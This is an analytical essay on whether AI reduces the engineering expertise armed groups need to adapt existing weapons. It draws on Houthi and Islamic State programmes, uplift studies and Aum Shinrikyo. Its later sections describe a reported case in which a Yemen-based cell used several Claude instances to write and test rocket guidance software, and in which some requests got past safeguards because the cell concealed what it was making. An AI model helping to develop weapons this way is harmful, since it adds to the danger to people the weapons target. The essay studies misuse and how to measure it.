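# Does AI lower the engineering expertise armed groups need to adapt existing weapons?

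## How do armed groups get and adapt weapons, and where do they need engineers?

A non-state armed group is an organisation that uses armed force and is not a recognised government. It can be anything from a cell of a few people to a movement that rules millions. These groups capture, import and copy weapons, then change them to suit the war they are fighting, but they rarely invent new ones. Adaptation here means modifying, integrating or troubleshooting weapons or components that a group already has or can buy.

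Adapting weapons takes technical skill that most fighters lack, and the work often stalls because a group has too few engineers. In the past, groups recruited people with technical training, brought in advisers from a friendly state, or hired contractors who did not know whom they were working for. AI systems can now do a good deal of the engineering work that is done on a computer, so a group might need fewer of these people. Judging whether it would requires some idea of what they did.

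### Routes of supply

Armed groups can get weapons most quickly by capturing them. When the Houthis, a movement from northern Yemen, seized the capital Sana'a in 2014, they took over the army's missiles and, according to The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis*, a study of Iran and its allied armed groups, many of the soldiers trained to fire them. The Islamic State, the jihadist group that held much of Iraq and Syria from 2014, armed itself from the depots of both countries' armies. James Beavan, the head of Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, told the journalist Matthias von Hein in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented* that the group later took weapons that foreign backers had sent through Turkey to Syrian rebels. But captured stocks run out, and the Houthis had probably fired the last of the army's longer-range missiles by mid-2017.

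A state sponsor can resupply its client, but the client may still need technical help to keep the equipment working. In the early 2000s Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guards Corps, the force that manages the country's allies abroad, gave three surveillance drones to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. A Lebanese businessman told American diplomats in 2005 that one had crashed and another had broken down and needed an Iranian technician to repair it, which left one fit to fly.

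Smugglers carry sponsors' gifts past blockades, as well as goods that groups have bought for themselves. Smuggling has become harder to distinguish from ordinary trade as weapons have come to contain more commercial parts. Conflict Armament Research traced goods in the Islamic State's weapons to more than 50 companies in over 20 countries. Most of these firms sold everyday industrial products and did not know where they would end up. Small drones are the clearest example of a weapon that starts as a consumer product. *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) argues that changes in drone technology keep lowering the barriers for groups that want to fly drones farther, faster and in greater numbers.

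The last route is the local workshop, where a group makes weapons or finishes partly made ones. Hamas, the Palestinian movement in Gaza, was building simple short-range rockets by about 2001. A group with workshops doesn't depend on any single supplier, but workshops are also where a shortage of engineers first becomes a problem.

### Which jobs need a specialist

Getting a weapon into service takes at least seven kinds of labour: sourcing, manufacture, software, integration, testing, repair and operation. Sourcing is a trader's job. The people who moved parts to the Houthis included businessmen in China and Djibouti, fishermen, truckers and well-connected tribal smugglers, and some of these people did not know what they were carrying. Operators need training, but groups can run courses for them. Routine manufacture needs machinists and someone to check their work, once a person who understands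 the weapon has settled the design.

Software, integration, testing and repair are harder to staff. The software in a drone or missile includes guidance software, which estimates the vehicle's position, steers it and keeps it stable. Integration means making separately made parts and software work together. Bought parts seldom do so at the first attempt, so someone has to troubleshoot, or find out why the device failed and fix it. A fighter can follow a checklist for a known fault, but only someone who understands how the whole system should behave can deal with an unknown one.

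Much of that understanding is tacit knowledge, skill gained through practice and personal teaching that written instructions do not fully convey. RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction*, a study of how terrorist groups learn, contrasts it with explicit knowledge such as blueprints, which passes easily between groups once there is a willing source. The study's opening case is the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland and decided early in its campaign to make its own mortars, reportedly with help from military reference books. It still had a long run of failures. Shells flew far off course into residential areas and schools, many failed to explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the men firing them. The group's engineers watched each model fail, changed it and tried again. Late in the campaign, the weapon was good enough for an attack on the prime minister's residence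 in Downing Street. The IRA had the explicit knowledge near the start, but gaining the tacit knowledge took years of testing that killed some of its own members and bystanders.

### The Houthi missile and drone programme

The Houthis learned mostly from a sponsor. Hezbollah advisers began working with them around 2006, according to a Century Foundation study of the movement's supply lines. The Houthis received few weapons at first, partly because Yemen was already full of small arms. Their contacts with Hezbollah and Iran grew after the uprisings of 2011. In January 2013, American and Yemeni naval forces stopped a boat carrying rockets and air-defence weapons, whose crew said they had sailed it from Iran. But when the Houthis entered Sana'a in 2014, their most advanced weapons were anti-tank missiles.

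In the first years of the war against a Saudi-led coalition, the Houthis relied on the captured army missiles, and then on Iranian-designed missiles and drones. Signs of local production appeared around 2018, when Houthi media showed Yemeni workers making drone parts and assembling munitions, and Yemeni security forces began to seize drone components in large numbers. By about 2020, United Nations investigators and other experts could tell that some of the missiles, drones and landmines they recovered came from Yemeni workshops, because the workmanship was poorer than in the earlier Iranian-made ones.

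Records of intercepted cargo show the same shift. The Century Foundation compiled a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures on land and at sea. Components and raw materials accounted for about 35 per cent of recorded seizures in 2020. In 2024 and 2025, materials for making weapons, rather than complete weapons, made up more than 80 per cent of the items. Of the forty items from 2015 to 2018, 37.5 per cent were of Iranian origin, far more than from any other country. Between 2021 and 2025, China was the largest source, with 35 per cent of everything seized, compared with 21 per cent for Iran.

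Seizures are a skewed sample because they include only what was intercepted. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but only five motors for such missiles have ever been seized, all in one shipment. But satellite data support the same conclusion. Night-time light rose from 2020, most sharply between 2023 and 2025, at isolated sites that the researchers think the Houthis use to make or store weapons.

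The engineers behind this were foreigners posted to Yemen and Yemenis trained abroad. Estimates of the foreign presence vary widely: Yemeni politicians speak of more than 1,500 foreign military advisers, while a former senior American commander suggested dozens. Thirty to forty Houthi operatives took a specialised drone and missile course in Syria in 2023, and more than seventy technicians attended a single session in Iraq in 2024. These courses took place at least five years after local assembly began, which suggests that the Houthis still needed training after their workshops were running.

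Houthi production lines first became visible about twelve years after the first Hezbollah advisers arrived, and the Houthis are still only partly independent. They make the bodies, fuel and explosives for their missiles but depend on Iran for designs, guidance systems and critical parts. An arms expert commissioned by the Century Foundation found an Iranian counterpart for every major Houthi missile and aerial drone.

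### The Islamic State's workshops and drones

The Islamic State had no state patron to send it engineers, but it held territory with factories, and by Beavan's account its core commanders were mostly former Iraqi military or intelligence officers. Its workshops made mortar rounds and rockets by the tens of thousands, and the captured ammunition that Beavan's investigators measured matched the group's written specifications. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) draws on the same field investigations to describe a system in which a central authority issued technical guidelines, separate factories handled separate stages of production, and inspectors signed off on the result. A few engineers can support large-scale production this way, because most of the workforce only has to follow the specification.

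The group ran its drones in a similar way. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) at West Point, the American military academy, analysed 21 documents from a building in Mosul. They show that the group had a formal drone unit under its manufacturing committee by 2015. After each mission, operators filled in a four-page form, ticking boxes for the type of flight and recording what had gone wrong. Two of the boxes were for attack missions, more than a year before the group was known for drone attacks. The documents are few and may not be typical, but they are consistent with the other evidence.

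Public signs of the group's interest in drones go back to at least 2013. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in a downed drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who had taken the drone to examine it. By the spring of 2017, the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month, and General Raymond Thomas, the head of American special operations, recalled a day that year with 70 drones in the air. By September, reported sightings had fallen to seven that month. The group took about four years to reach its peak and lost the capability within months as it was driven out of its cities.

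None of this took advanced engineering. The drones were mostly shop-bought models with simple additions, and an industry specialist told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler could put together" the equipment on the group's purchase lists. Rassler attributes the success to that simplicity, a supply chain of at least 16 companies in seven or more countries, and the bureaucracy that expanded the programme.

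The group searched widely for the technical people it did need. Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, already ran electronics and web businesses in Britain and Bangladesh, and they used their companies to buy drone parts and move money. A Tunisian recruit worked as a drone developer. The group also appealed to engineers and scientists on the messaging service Telegram for help with specific problems, so that experts could contribute without travelling.

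It also hired outsiders under false pretences. Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) reports that in 2015 a British front company set up by one of the group's weapon designers hired software and hardware suppliers in North America and Asia to build a system that could spot and follow flying objects, supposedly weather balloons. The investigators think the system may have been meant for automated air defence. Some suppliers became suspicious and ended their contracts, and there is no evidence that anyone finished it. A more ambitious drone project also seems to have failed. In 2017 a clearance team in Mosul found a complete jet engine for a much larger aircraft, and its condition suggested that technicians had tried and failed to start it.

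The Islamic State did very well at mass production and at small changes to commercial products, but poorly at projects that needed new software or the integration of unfamiliar parts. Money and access to suppliers do not explain the difference, since the group had enough of both to place the orders. Lack of time might explain it, because the coalition against the group was closing in throughout. But a shortage of people who could make a complicated system work fits the evidence at least as well.

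The group lost most of this when it lost its territory. By late 2020 its procurement network was largely gone. In DW's *Study shows how IS built arsenal in Middle East* (2020), a terrorism researcher said that, according to the Iraqi government, the group had only light weapons left. Its supporters moved their technical teaching online, and Sangwan (2026), in *Modern Warfare*, describes a steady stream of improvised guides and short tutorials. These can spread explicit knowledge widely, but they are less effective than a workshop with an experienced engineer.

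### The capability ladder

*Beyond the Axis* describes how armed groups in general move up a "capability ladder" with five stages. It draws on more than 250 interviews and traces the spread of long-range attack drones among Iran's allies. The third column below is an interpretation of its evidence on who does the technical work.

| Stage | What the group does | Where the technical skill comes from | Example |
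|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Receives money, arms and basic training | The sponsor | Al-Shabaab in Somalia, with the Houthis as sponsor |
| Fight | Trains in insurgent tactics and sends promising recruits abroad | The sponsor's trainers, and a few local engineers and machinists | The Afghan Fatemiyoun Division |
| Strike | Uses long-range drones, rockets or missiles that the sponsor supplies | The sponsor's advisers in the field | Kata'eb Hezbollah in Iraq |
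| Build | Makes such weapons from imported parts | The group's own engineers, with continuing outside training | Hamas |
| Expand | Trains and equips other groups | The group's own instructors | Hezbollah and the Houthis |

The important step is the one to Build, where a group reaches what the researchers call a capability tipping point. It can then make advanced weapons from parts that arrive through its own supply chains, and it can lose an engineer or a smuggler without the whole effort collapsing. To get there, it must recruit beyond its founders. Hezbollah's original circle of fighters and clerics could not have run a drone programme, so the movement drew on families it had courted since the 1980s. One family produced a buyer of electronics, the owner of a phone-importing business and, eventually, a specialist in satellite-guided drones. Iran ran months-long courses for Hamas members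 with backgrounds in physics and chemistry, who went home able to design weapons and find the parts.

A shortage of engineers is only one reason armed groups stop advancing. The researchers list five factors: internal organisation, the reach of a group's networks (which includes access to engineers), material constraints such as territory and supply routes, the sponsor's trust, and outside events. The Fatemiyoun stayed on the Fight rung of the ladder because Iran wanted infantry for Syria and gave them no chance to become anything else. Kata'eb Hezbollah has little reason to build weapons because Iran, just across the border, can supply finished ones. More engineering help would have changed little for either group. The ladder also describes groups whose patron decides which of them may advance, but the Islamic State reached large-scale production without a patron.

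Groups that lacked engineering skill, though, were slow to acquire it. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham spent more than ten years on research, development and training for the drone unit that helped it take Damascus in 2024. According to a United Nations report from the same year, al-Shabaab appears to be recruiting engineers. A group can use a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision, without recruiting anyone or getting a sponsor's approval. A weapons cell in Yemen has already used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Of the seven jobs listed, software is the one that a coding agent most obviously fits. How far AI can supply the labour that once came from recruits and sponsors will depend on whether it can also handle integration and troubleshooting,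 which rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

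## How does adapting existing weapons differ from building them from nothing?

The claim that AI helps armed groups with weapons can mean two things. The building claim is that AI gives a group a class of weapon it could not otherwise have. The adaptation claim is that AI reduces the specialists, time or failed attempts a group needs to improve weapons it already has. Building from nothing means developing a class of weapon for which the group has no hardware, supplier or experience. For example, a movement with a rocket workshop is adapting when it tries to make its rockets more reliable, while a cell that has only a laptop would be building its first rocket from nothing.

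Public warnings tend to be about building weapons from nothing, and sceptics usually address the same claim. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that AI can lower expertise barriers, "allowing more actors to cause harm". Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, ask what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do yesterday. For research and attack planning, they find "efficiency gains rather than novel capabilities". That counts against the claim that AI helps groups build weapons from nothing, but not against the claim that it helps them adapt existing ones, which is about efficiency. A group that needs two engineers instead of six may be much more dangerous, even without a novel capability.

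OpenAI and Anthropic draw a similar but not identical distinction in their own rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates "High" capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons, and another for AI that could stand in for a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team developing new ones. Both companies wrote these rules to address catastrophic risks, and none of the thresholds is about a group improving its rockets or drones.

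### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more a group achieves with AI than it would with its other resources, including web search and human advisers. Good advice from a model produces no uplift if the group could have got the same advice from a manual or a trainer. The Houthis had Iranian and Hezbollah instructors for years, so a model that repeated what the instructors taught would have added little. The same model might have added a lot for the Islamic State, which had no patron.

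*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI model can give expert-level advice without materially improving its users' plans. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, asked 527 people without specialist expertise to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used ordinary web search and others used an unreleased AI model, and experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 to 69 per cent of cases, depending on the field. Yet the plans improved enough to meet the researchers' test for material uplift in only one field, radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the team tested it again.

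The size of the uplift also depends on the chosen baseline. Gupta and colleagues compared the model with public tools. Anthropic's threshold for replacing specialists compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists further disagreements: RAND researchers count any improvement in human performance as uplift, while OpenAI has used the word for the change from one model version to the next. The guidelines recommend that each study state which people, task, setting and AI system its result covers. A usable statement about an armed group might be that a workshop with two trained technicians and no foreign adviser had half as many failed tests after starting to use a particular coding agent.

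That example is about doing a job with fewer failures. To show that AI gave a group a new ability, an analyst must point to a working weapon and give a convincing reason to think the group could not have got it another way. To show that a group works faster, more cheaply or with fewer experts, the analyst must compare the months, money, people or failures involved with AI and without it. Nobody can rerun a real weapons programme without AI, so the figure without AI is always an estimate, drawn from the group's own past or from similar groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift in its cyber cases as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and assesses the difference in speed, scale and depth. These categories are sensible, but analysts who use them must still guess what the actor would have done without AI.

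An overall figure can also hide which parts of a task AI helped with. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points along a task. In that study, the AI gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment, which confused them badly. A group could likewise gain from AI at one stage of a project and lose time because of it at the next.

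### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a group's chance of success in one attempt is the product of three scores between 0 and 1, which measure its access to hardware, hands-on skill and software skill. Group A is trying to build from nothing, so it has almost no hardware and little practical experience. Group B has a working weapon that it wants to improve. AI raises both groups' software skill from 0.2 to 0.8.

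| | Hardware access | Hands-on skill | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.112 | 0.448 | 0.336 |

Both groups become four times as likely to succeed, because software skill has gone up fourfold and nothing else has changed. That ratio hides how much more AI helps a group that already has the other things it needs, since B's chance of success rises by 112 times as much as A's. Each group's increase is the rise in software skill, 0.6, multiplied by the product of its other two scores, which is 0.005 for A and 0.56 for B.

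If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, A needs an average of 1,000 attempts to succeed once without AI and 250 with it. In either case, it will probably run out of money or people first. B needs an average of about nine attempts without AI and slightly more than two with it.

Economists call this kind of process O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one bad part can ruin an otherwise good product. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a related theory of how AI automates work, concludes that when the steps of an ordinary job depend on each other, the share of steps AI can do is a poor guide to how much difference AI will make.

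When the inputs are multiplied, a strong one can still make up for some of the weakness in another. In a stricter model, the score equals the scarcest input, or bottleneck. Group A then scores 0.05 both before and after AI, because hardware remains its bottleneck. Group B rises from 0.2 to 0.7 as its bottleneck shifts from software to hands-on skill. Even perfect software would leave B at 0.7 in this model, whereas it would raise B from 0.448 to 0.56 in the multiplied version.

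Real projects probably fall between the two models. A drone that cannot stay stable is useless however well it is made, which fits the stricter model. But rough workmanship usually makes a weapon less reliable without making it worthless.

Both models treat the inputs as separate, but AI might also help a technician diagnose a fault or a buyer find a supplier, which would raise the other two scores. If AI did that for A, the example would understate A's gain, perhaps by a lot. The models also don't include learning from failure, the enemy's efforts to stop the work, or the chance that the AI refuses to help or gets something wrong.

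The most serious omission is the harm each group would do if it succeeded. If A's weapon would do more than 112 times as much damage as B's improvement, A's tiny gain would add more expected harm than B's large one. The same would be true if there were more than 112 groups like A for every group like B. So AI companies can reasonably worry about novices and biological weapons even if the novices will nearly always fail.

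### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, is the best-documented group to have attempted something like A's task with far more resources than A has. By the time of the attack, it had about 10,000 members and roughly two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) reports that the cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities for them. The head of its biological programme had moved from veterinary studies to doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Much of what outsiders know about the programmes comes from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, which *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) used to reconstruct the work.

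The biological programme failed completely. Between 1990 and 1993, the cult repeatedly attacked targets including the Japanese parliament and American naval bases with material it believed to be deadly, and apparently harmed nobody. Several of its members were accidentally exposed and stayed well. When neighbours complained about the smell from one building, the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

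The chemical programme did better, though unevenly. Aum made small amounts of several agents and tried to assassinate individuals with some of them, but most of these attempts failed. It made larger amounts of sarin and killed people with it more than once. The underground attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. That toll was terrible, but very small compared with the cult's hope of bringing about the end of the world.

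Tacit knowledge explains part of the difference. The head of the cult's biological programme had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria, which the cult was trying to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the study's launch that such work takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He thought that formal training carried over better to the chemical work. Money and a scientific education in a neighbouring field were therefore not enough.

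Bleek's analysis suggests that fixing one problem would not have saved Aum's biological programme, because any of several others could still have made it fail. Aum was in the same position as Group A, which has more than one low score. But Bleek also thinks that Aum's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task. The cult had a short attention span and began large-scale production without evidence that its product worked. A capable adviser, human or AI, might have corrected some of these mistakes if the leaders had been willing to listen.

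Aum was a very strange organisation, whose members also took an interest in earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, so one can't conclude much from its record alone. But al-Qaeda, which was far more disciplined, also invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research, and Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin note that it has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability.

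### Cases that are hard to classify

Some groups reach a new class of weapon through a long series of small changes. The Islamic State built its drone programme this way, adapting something it already had at each step until it had a kind of air force. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke write that terrorist groups usually progress this way, starting with clumsy experiments and then refining the technology and tactics until use rises sharply and governments respond.

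If AI helps with each step, a group can end up with a new class of weapon without building one from nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group must complete ten steps and has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each. Its chance of finishing is about 11 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the chance of finishing rises to about 35 per cent. Broekaert and Clarke make the general point that small efficiencies can compound into large effects. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the terrorism scholars Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian likewise expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

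Armed groups can also lose expertise. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became cruder and less lethal, which Broekaert and Clarke attribute mainly to the deaths of skilled engineers. AI might reduce the effect of such losses when the missing skill is in software, since a replacement could ask a model to explain the code. It would help much less with skills that the engineers had never written down.

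A new group that buys nearly complete components has no experience, like Group A, but its hardware is almost as good as Group B's. It counts as adapting, because adaptation includes work on components that a group can buy. Suppose its invented scores are 0.8 for hardware, 0.1 for hands-on skill and 0.2 for software. With the same AI help, its chance of success rises from 0.016 to 0.064 if the inputs multiply. If the scarcest input alone determines the chance, it stays at 0.1, because the group still has nobody who can make the parts work together. The Islamic State's more ambitious projects seem to have stalled for the same reason.

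Hardware and experience usually go together, but a group can have one without the other. Commercial drones have made that more common, which weakens the assumption that new groups are harmless beginners. A beginner who can buy a drone may need only a few months of practice to reach Group B's position, whereas Aum spent years on biological weapons and never got them to work.

Some programmes are hard to classify because they adapt existing weapons and build new ones at the same time. Anthropic reports that the weapons cell in Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, a manoeuvring craft that very few states have fielded. The rocket is much closer to adaptation than the glide vehicle is. Anthropic judges that, overall, the actors in its weapons cases were refining software for hardware they had and understood,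 which describes the rocket better than the glide vehicle. Aum also did both kinds of work, buying Soviet-designed rifles and the equipment to copy them while it pursued weapons it had never handled.

It makes more sense to classify each task as adaptation or building from nothing than to classify a whole group or programme. But AI help with adaptation may still advance a project to build from nothing, even if the AI contributes nothing to it directly. If a coding agent saves an engineer six months on adapting a rocket, the engineer can spend those months building a missile from nothing.

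### Is the difference only one of degree?

A critic could use these cases to argue that building and adaptation are two ends of one scale, and that the claims about them differ only in how much help AI gives. No group starts from nothing, since even the most ambitious groups buy tools and read textbooks. How new a weapon is also depends on how broadly its class is defined, so an armed drone can be seen as a new weapon or as a small change to a camera drone. Finally, saving time can give a group a weapon it could not otherwise have had. A group that will be destroyed in three years cannot complete a ten-year project, but it can if AI cuts the work to two years.

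The critic is right that there is no sharp line, but the worked example doesn't depend on one, since it places Groups A and B on the same three scales. Both groups receive the same amount of AI help, so a planner who knows only that amount can't tell what the help will do for each group. The planner also has to know which input is scarce, because that determines whether to watch for software work, hardware purchases or the arrival of a trainer.

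Some experimental evidence suggests that measuring both kinds of help on a single scale would be misleading. Gupta and colleagues measured help with writing a plan from scratch (generative uplift) separately from help with improving an existing plan (revisionist uplift). In at least one of the four fields, the two moved in opposite directions, and both changes were statistically significant. That would be surprising if the two kinds of help differed only in amount.

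The experiment is only a rough guide to weapons workshops, because the participants revised documents and never touched a device. The measure of revisionist uplift is also weaker than the other measure. It compares each participant's first plan, written without the model, with a version revised on a second day with the model's help. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the researchers can't separate the effect of AI from that of another day's work. An extra day should normally improve a plan, so it can't easily explain why revision would make plans worse in a given field. If the plans written from scratch got worse instead, the extra day could account for some or all of the apparent benefit of revision.

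## What did the weapons cell in Yemen use AI for, and what did it achieve?

A group in northern Yemen used AI to develop a rocket and then fired one, whereas the volunteers in Amazon's experiment only worked on documents. Anthropic described the case in its September 2026 report on the misuse of Claude. The company calls the group GTG-87001, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its internal label for people it has found abusing AI. None of the six conventional weapons cases in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

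### Three weapons and several copies of Claude

The cell had three projects: a guided rocket, a multistage ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles called "R2000". The Associated Press explains in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* that the makers of such a family can fit different warheads and guidance systems to one basic design, which is cheaper than designing each missile separately. One R2000 variant included a hypersonic glide vehicle.

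Anthropic says the cell used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, "in place of human software engineers" to develop guidance software. The agent helped get freely available flight software running on a cheap commercial computer. The cell also used it to write and adjust the code that estimates a vehicle's position and steers it, and to simulate flights.

Besides writing code, the AI did some integration, by making software work on a particular device, and some testing, by simulating flight. But it did only the parts of those jobs that people can do at a keyboard. Somebody still had to make the rocket, install its electronics and take it to a place where they could fire it.

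The cell ran several instances of Claude at once: one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the first one's code. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating work to a small team. If the comparison is right, the cell used Claude in place of a software team's junior members but still needed a senior person to decide what the software should do, divide up the work and judge whether the result was good enough to fly. The reviewing instance could catch some mistakes, but it was probably prone to some of the same errors as the one that wrote the code.

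Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests to Claude, but others got through because the cell concealed what it was making.

### The failed test

The cell used Claude to write and refine software for a guided rocket, which it test-fired, apparently without success. Within hours, its members returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong. According to Outlook Business' *Missile Development Meets Claude* (2026), this included analysing data recorded during the test. The article notes that Anthropic does not say Claude launched or controlled the rocket.

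Anthropic inferred the failure from the cell's request for help, without observing the launch. The request is good evidence that the cell was unhappy with the result, but little evidence of the cause. The software might have been wrong, a part might have broken, or the rocket might have flown as designed but been designed poorly. It's also unclear whether Claude found the fault or whether the cell ever fired another rocket.

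The cell's quick return to Claude matters because troubleshooting is one of the jobs for which armed groups most need experienced engineers. The Provisional IRA took years to improve its mortars by watching them fail. If AI could reliably explain a failure on the day it happened, a group might need far fewer tests. But the Yemen case shows only that the cell asked for an explanation within hours. A quick answer can be wrong, and acting on a wrong one could waste another rocket.

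One failed test is also weak evidence that the AI's work was poor. New rockets often fail, including those that experienced state programmes build.

### What survived the bans

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the cell, but the company says the cell had by then built an offline simulation toolkit that needed neither Claude nor commercial engineering software such as MATLAB. The toolkit should let the cell keep testing changes to its software without firing a rocket each time. The more closely the simulated rocket behaves like the real one, the more useful the toolkit is. The failed test may have exposed a mismatch between the two, but it may also have produced data that the cell could use to correct it.

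Anthropic's bans ended the Yemen cell's access to Claude through the banned accounts, but its members kept their hardware, whatever they had learned and, presumably, the code they had saved. Anthropic defines "disrupted" in its weapons cases as having banned every account it could link to an actor, "which shut down the whole operation", but that last claim is too strong for Yemen.

The toolkit also makes the benefit of AI harder to measure. A group that loses its account can no longer ask the model for advice, but it can keep using a tool it made with the model for as long as the tool works and somebody understands it well enough to maintain it.

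### What Anthropic could and could not see

Anthropic could examine the cell's requests to Claude and Claude's output, but it could not inspect the workshop and acknowledges that it had limited visibility of the overall development programme. The table separates what Anthropic observed from what it or others have inferred.

| Subject | Observed | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The cell used Claude to write, review and simulate guidance software | The cell would otherwise have needed more engineers | How many more, and how well the software worked |
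| Rocket test | The cell returned to Claude within hours to diagnose a problem | The test failed | The cause, and whether the cell fixed it |
| Hardware and skill | The cell worked on software for particular equipment | Its members already had the equipment and knew how to use it | How far work had progressed away from Claude |
| After the bans | Evidence of an offline simulation toolkit | The cell could continue some of its work | Whether it did |
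| Identity | The cell was in northern Yemen | It belonged to the Houthis or worked for them | Who its members were and who paid them |

Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. Given the company's limited view, this doesn't prove that the cell never did.

Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and it has conflicting interests. The case advertises its models' capability and its investigators' vigilance, but it also shows that its safeguards let weapons work through, which gives the company a reason to play down how much Claude helped. Nobody outside the company can check its account against the full set of conversations. Analysts can only judge whether the account fits what they know about Yemen. Those who spoke to the Associated Press thought it plausible that the Houthis were using Claude, though one doubted that they could build the most advanced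 weapon on the list.

### Which programmes were adaptation?

The guided rocket is the clearest case of adaptation, because the cell had a rocket to fire and was adding software to commercial electronics. It is also the only one of the three programmes that Anthropic says reached a live test.

The cell almost certainly could not have built the glide vehicle. Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told the Associated Press that the Houthis might be asking Claude about hypersonic missiles but had nowhere near the technical or production capabilities to build them. They would have had to develop the vehicle from scratch, even if they planned to put it on a familiar missile. Ball thought the Houthis were probably trying to rely less on Iranian shipments, which suggests a more modest purpose for the R2000 family as a whole.

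The long-range ballistic missile is harder to classify because the answer depends on who the cell was. A small independent group would have been attempting to build one almost from nothing, whereas the Houthis already had missiles of roughly this range. *Houthis make 'major leap' building advanced missiles with greater Middle East range* (The National, 2026) gives a range of 1,800 km for their Palestine-2, a variant of an Iranian missile. It also reports that Conflict Armament Research investigated four shipping containers that reached Yemen from China in June and October 2025. They held custom-made parts for the body and motor of an Iranian-designed missile. The investigators concluded that the Houthis had moved beyond reassembling Iranian systems.

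Even so, the Houthis do not seem able to make such a missile on their own. Nawaf Obaid of King's College London told The National that they had "not yet mastered" the technology and that Iranian experts in Yemen were speeding up their progress. He thought the work was technically possible for them but that they were short of time. Fabian Hinz of Conflict Armament Research was less sure how far they had got. He told the Wall Street Journal that the imports could mean the Houthis were already building the missiles or were trying and not quite succeeding, according to Dnews' *Οι αντάρτες Χούθι κατασκευάζουν βαλλιστικούς πυραύλους με κινεζικά εξαρτήματα*, a Greek account of the newspaper's story.

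If the cell was part of the Houthi movement, the ballistic missile was an ambitious adaptation. It would have used designs, parts and advisers that the movement already had or could get, but required manufacturing skills that the movement was still acquiring.

The cell was familiar with its hardware, something Anthropic notes in all its weapons-development cases, and this explains why it could use Claude productively on the rocket. That familiarity does not make the cell's stated goals realistic. A coding agent makes it easy to start a project, so a few people can write simulations of a missile they could never build. The projects found in a group's conversations with an AI model are therefore poor evidence of what the group can do. Such projects could even harm the group if they draw its few engineers away from weapons that might work.

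### Who was behind the cell?

Anthropic does not name the Houthis. The Straits Times notes in *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* that the company did not say whether the actors belonged to the movement. But CNN wrote that the report "appears to point to" the Houthis, and The New York Times wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context "makes clear" that it refers to them. In October, a UA.News headline, *Anthropic says Houthis used Claude to develop missiles*, attributed to Anthropic a claim it did not make.

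These accounts seem to rest largely on the same clue, the cell's location in Houthi-controlled territory. It is a strong clue because a group there could hardly run three missile programmes and fire a rocket without the Houthis finding out, and would probably need their permission. But the location does not show whether the people using the AI were Houthi engineers, contractors or foreign advisers.

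Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told the Associated Press that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think the movement would rely on open sources to develop weapons, and said it had its own production capabilities. His denial that the Houthis depend on such tools does not rule out that some of their engineers use them. The Houthis also have a reason to present their weapons as their own work.

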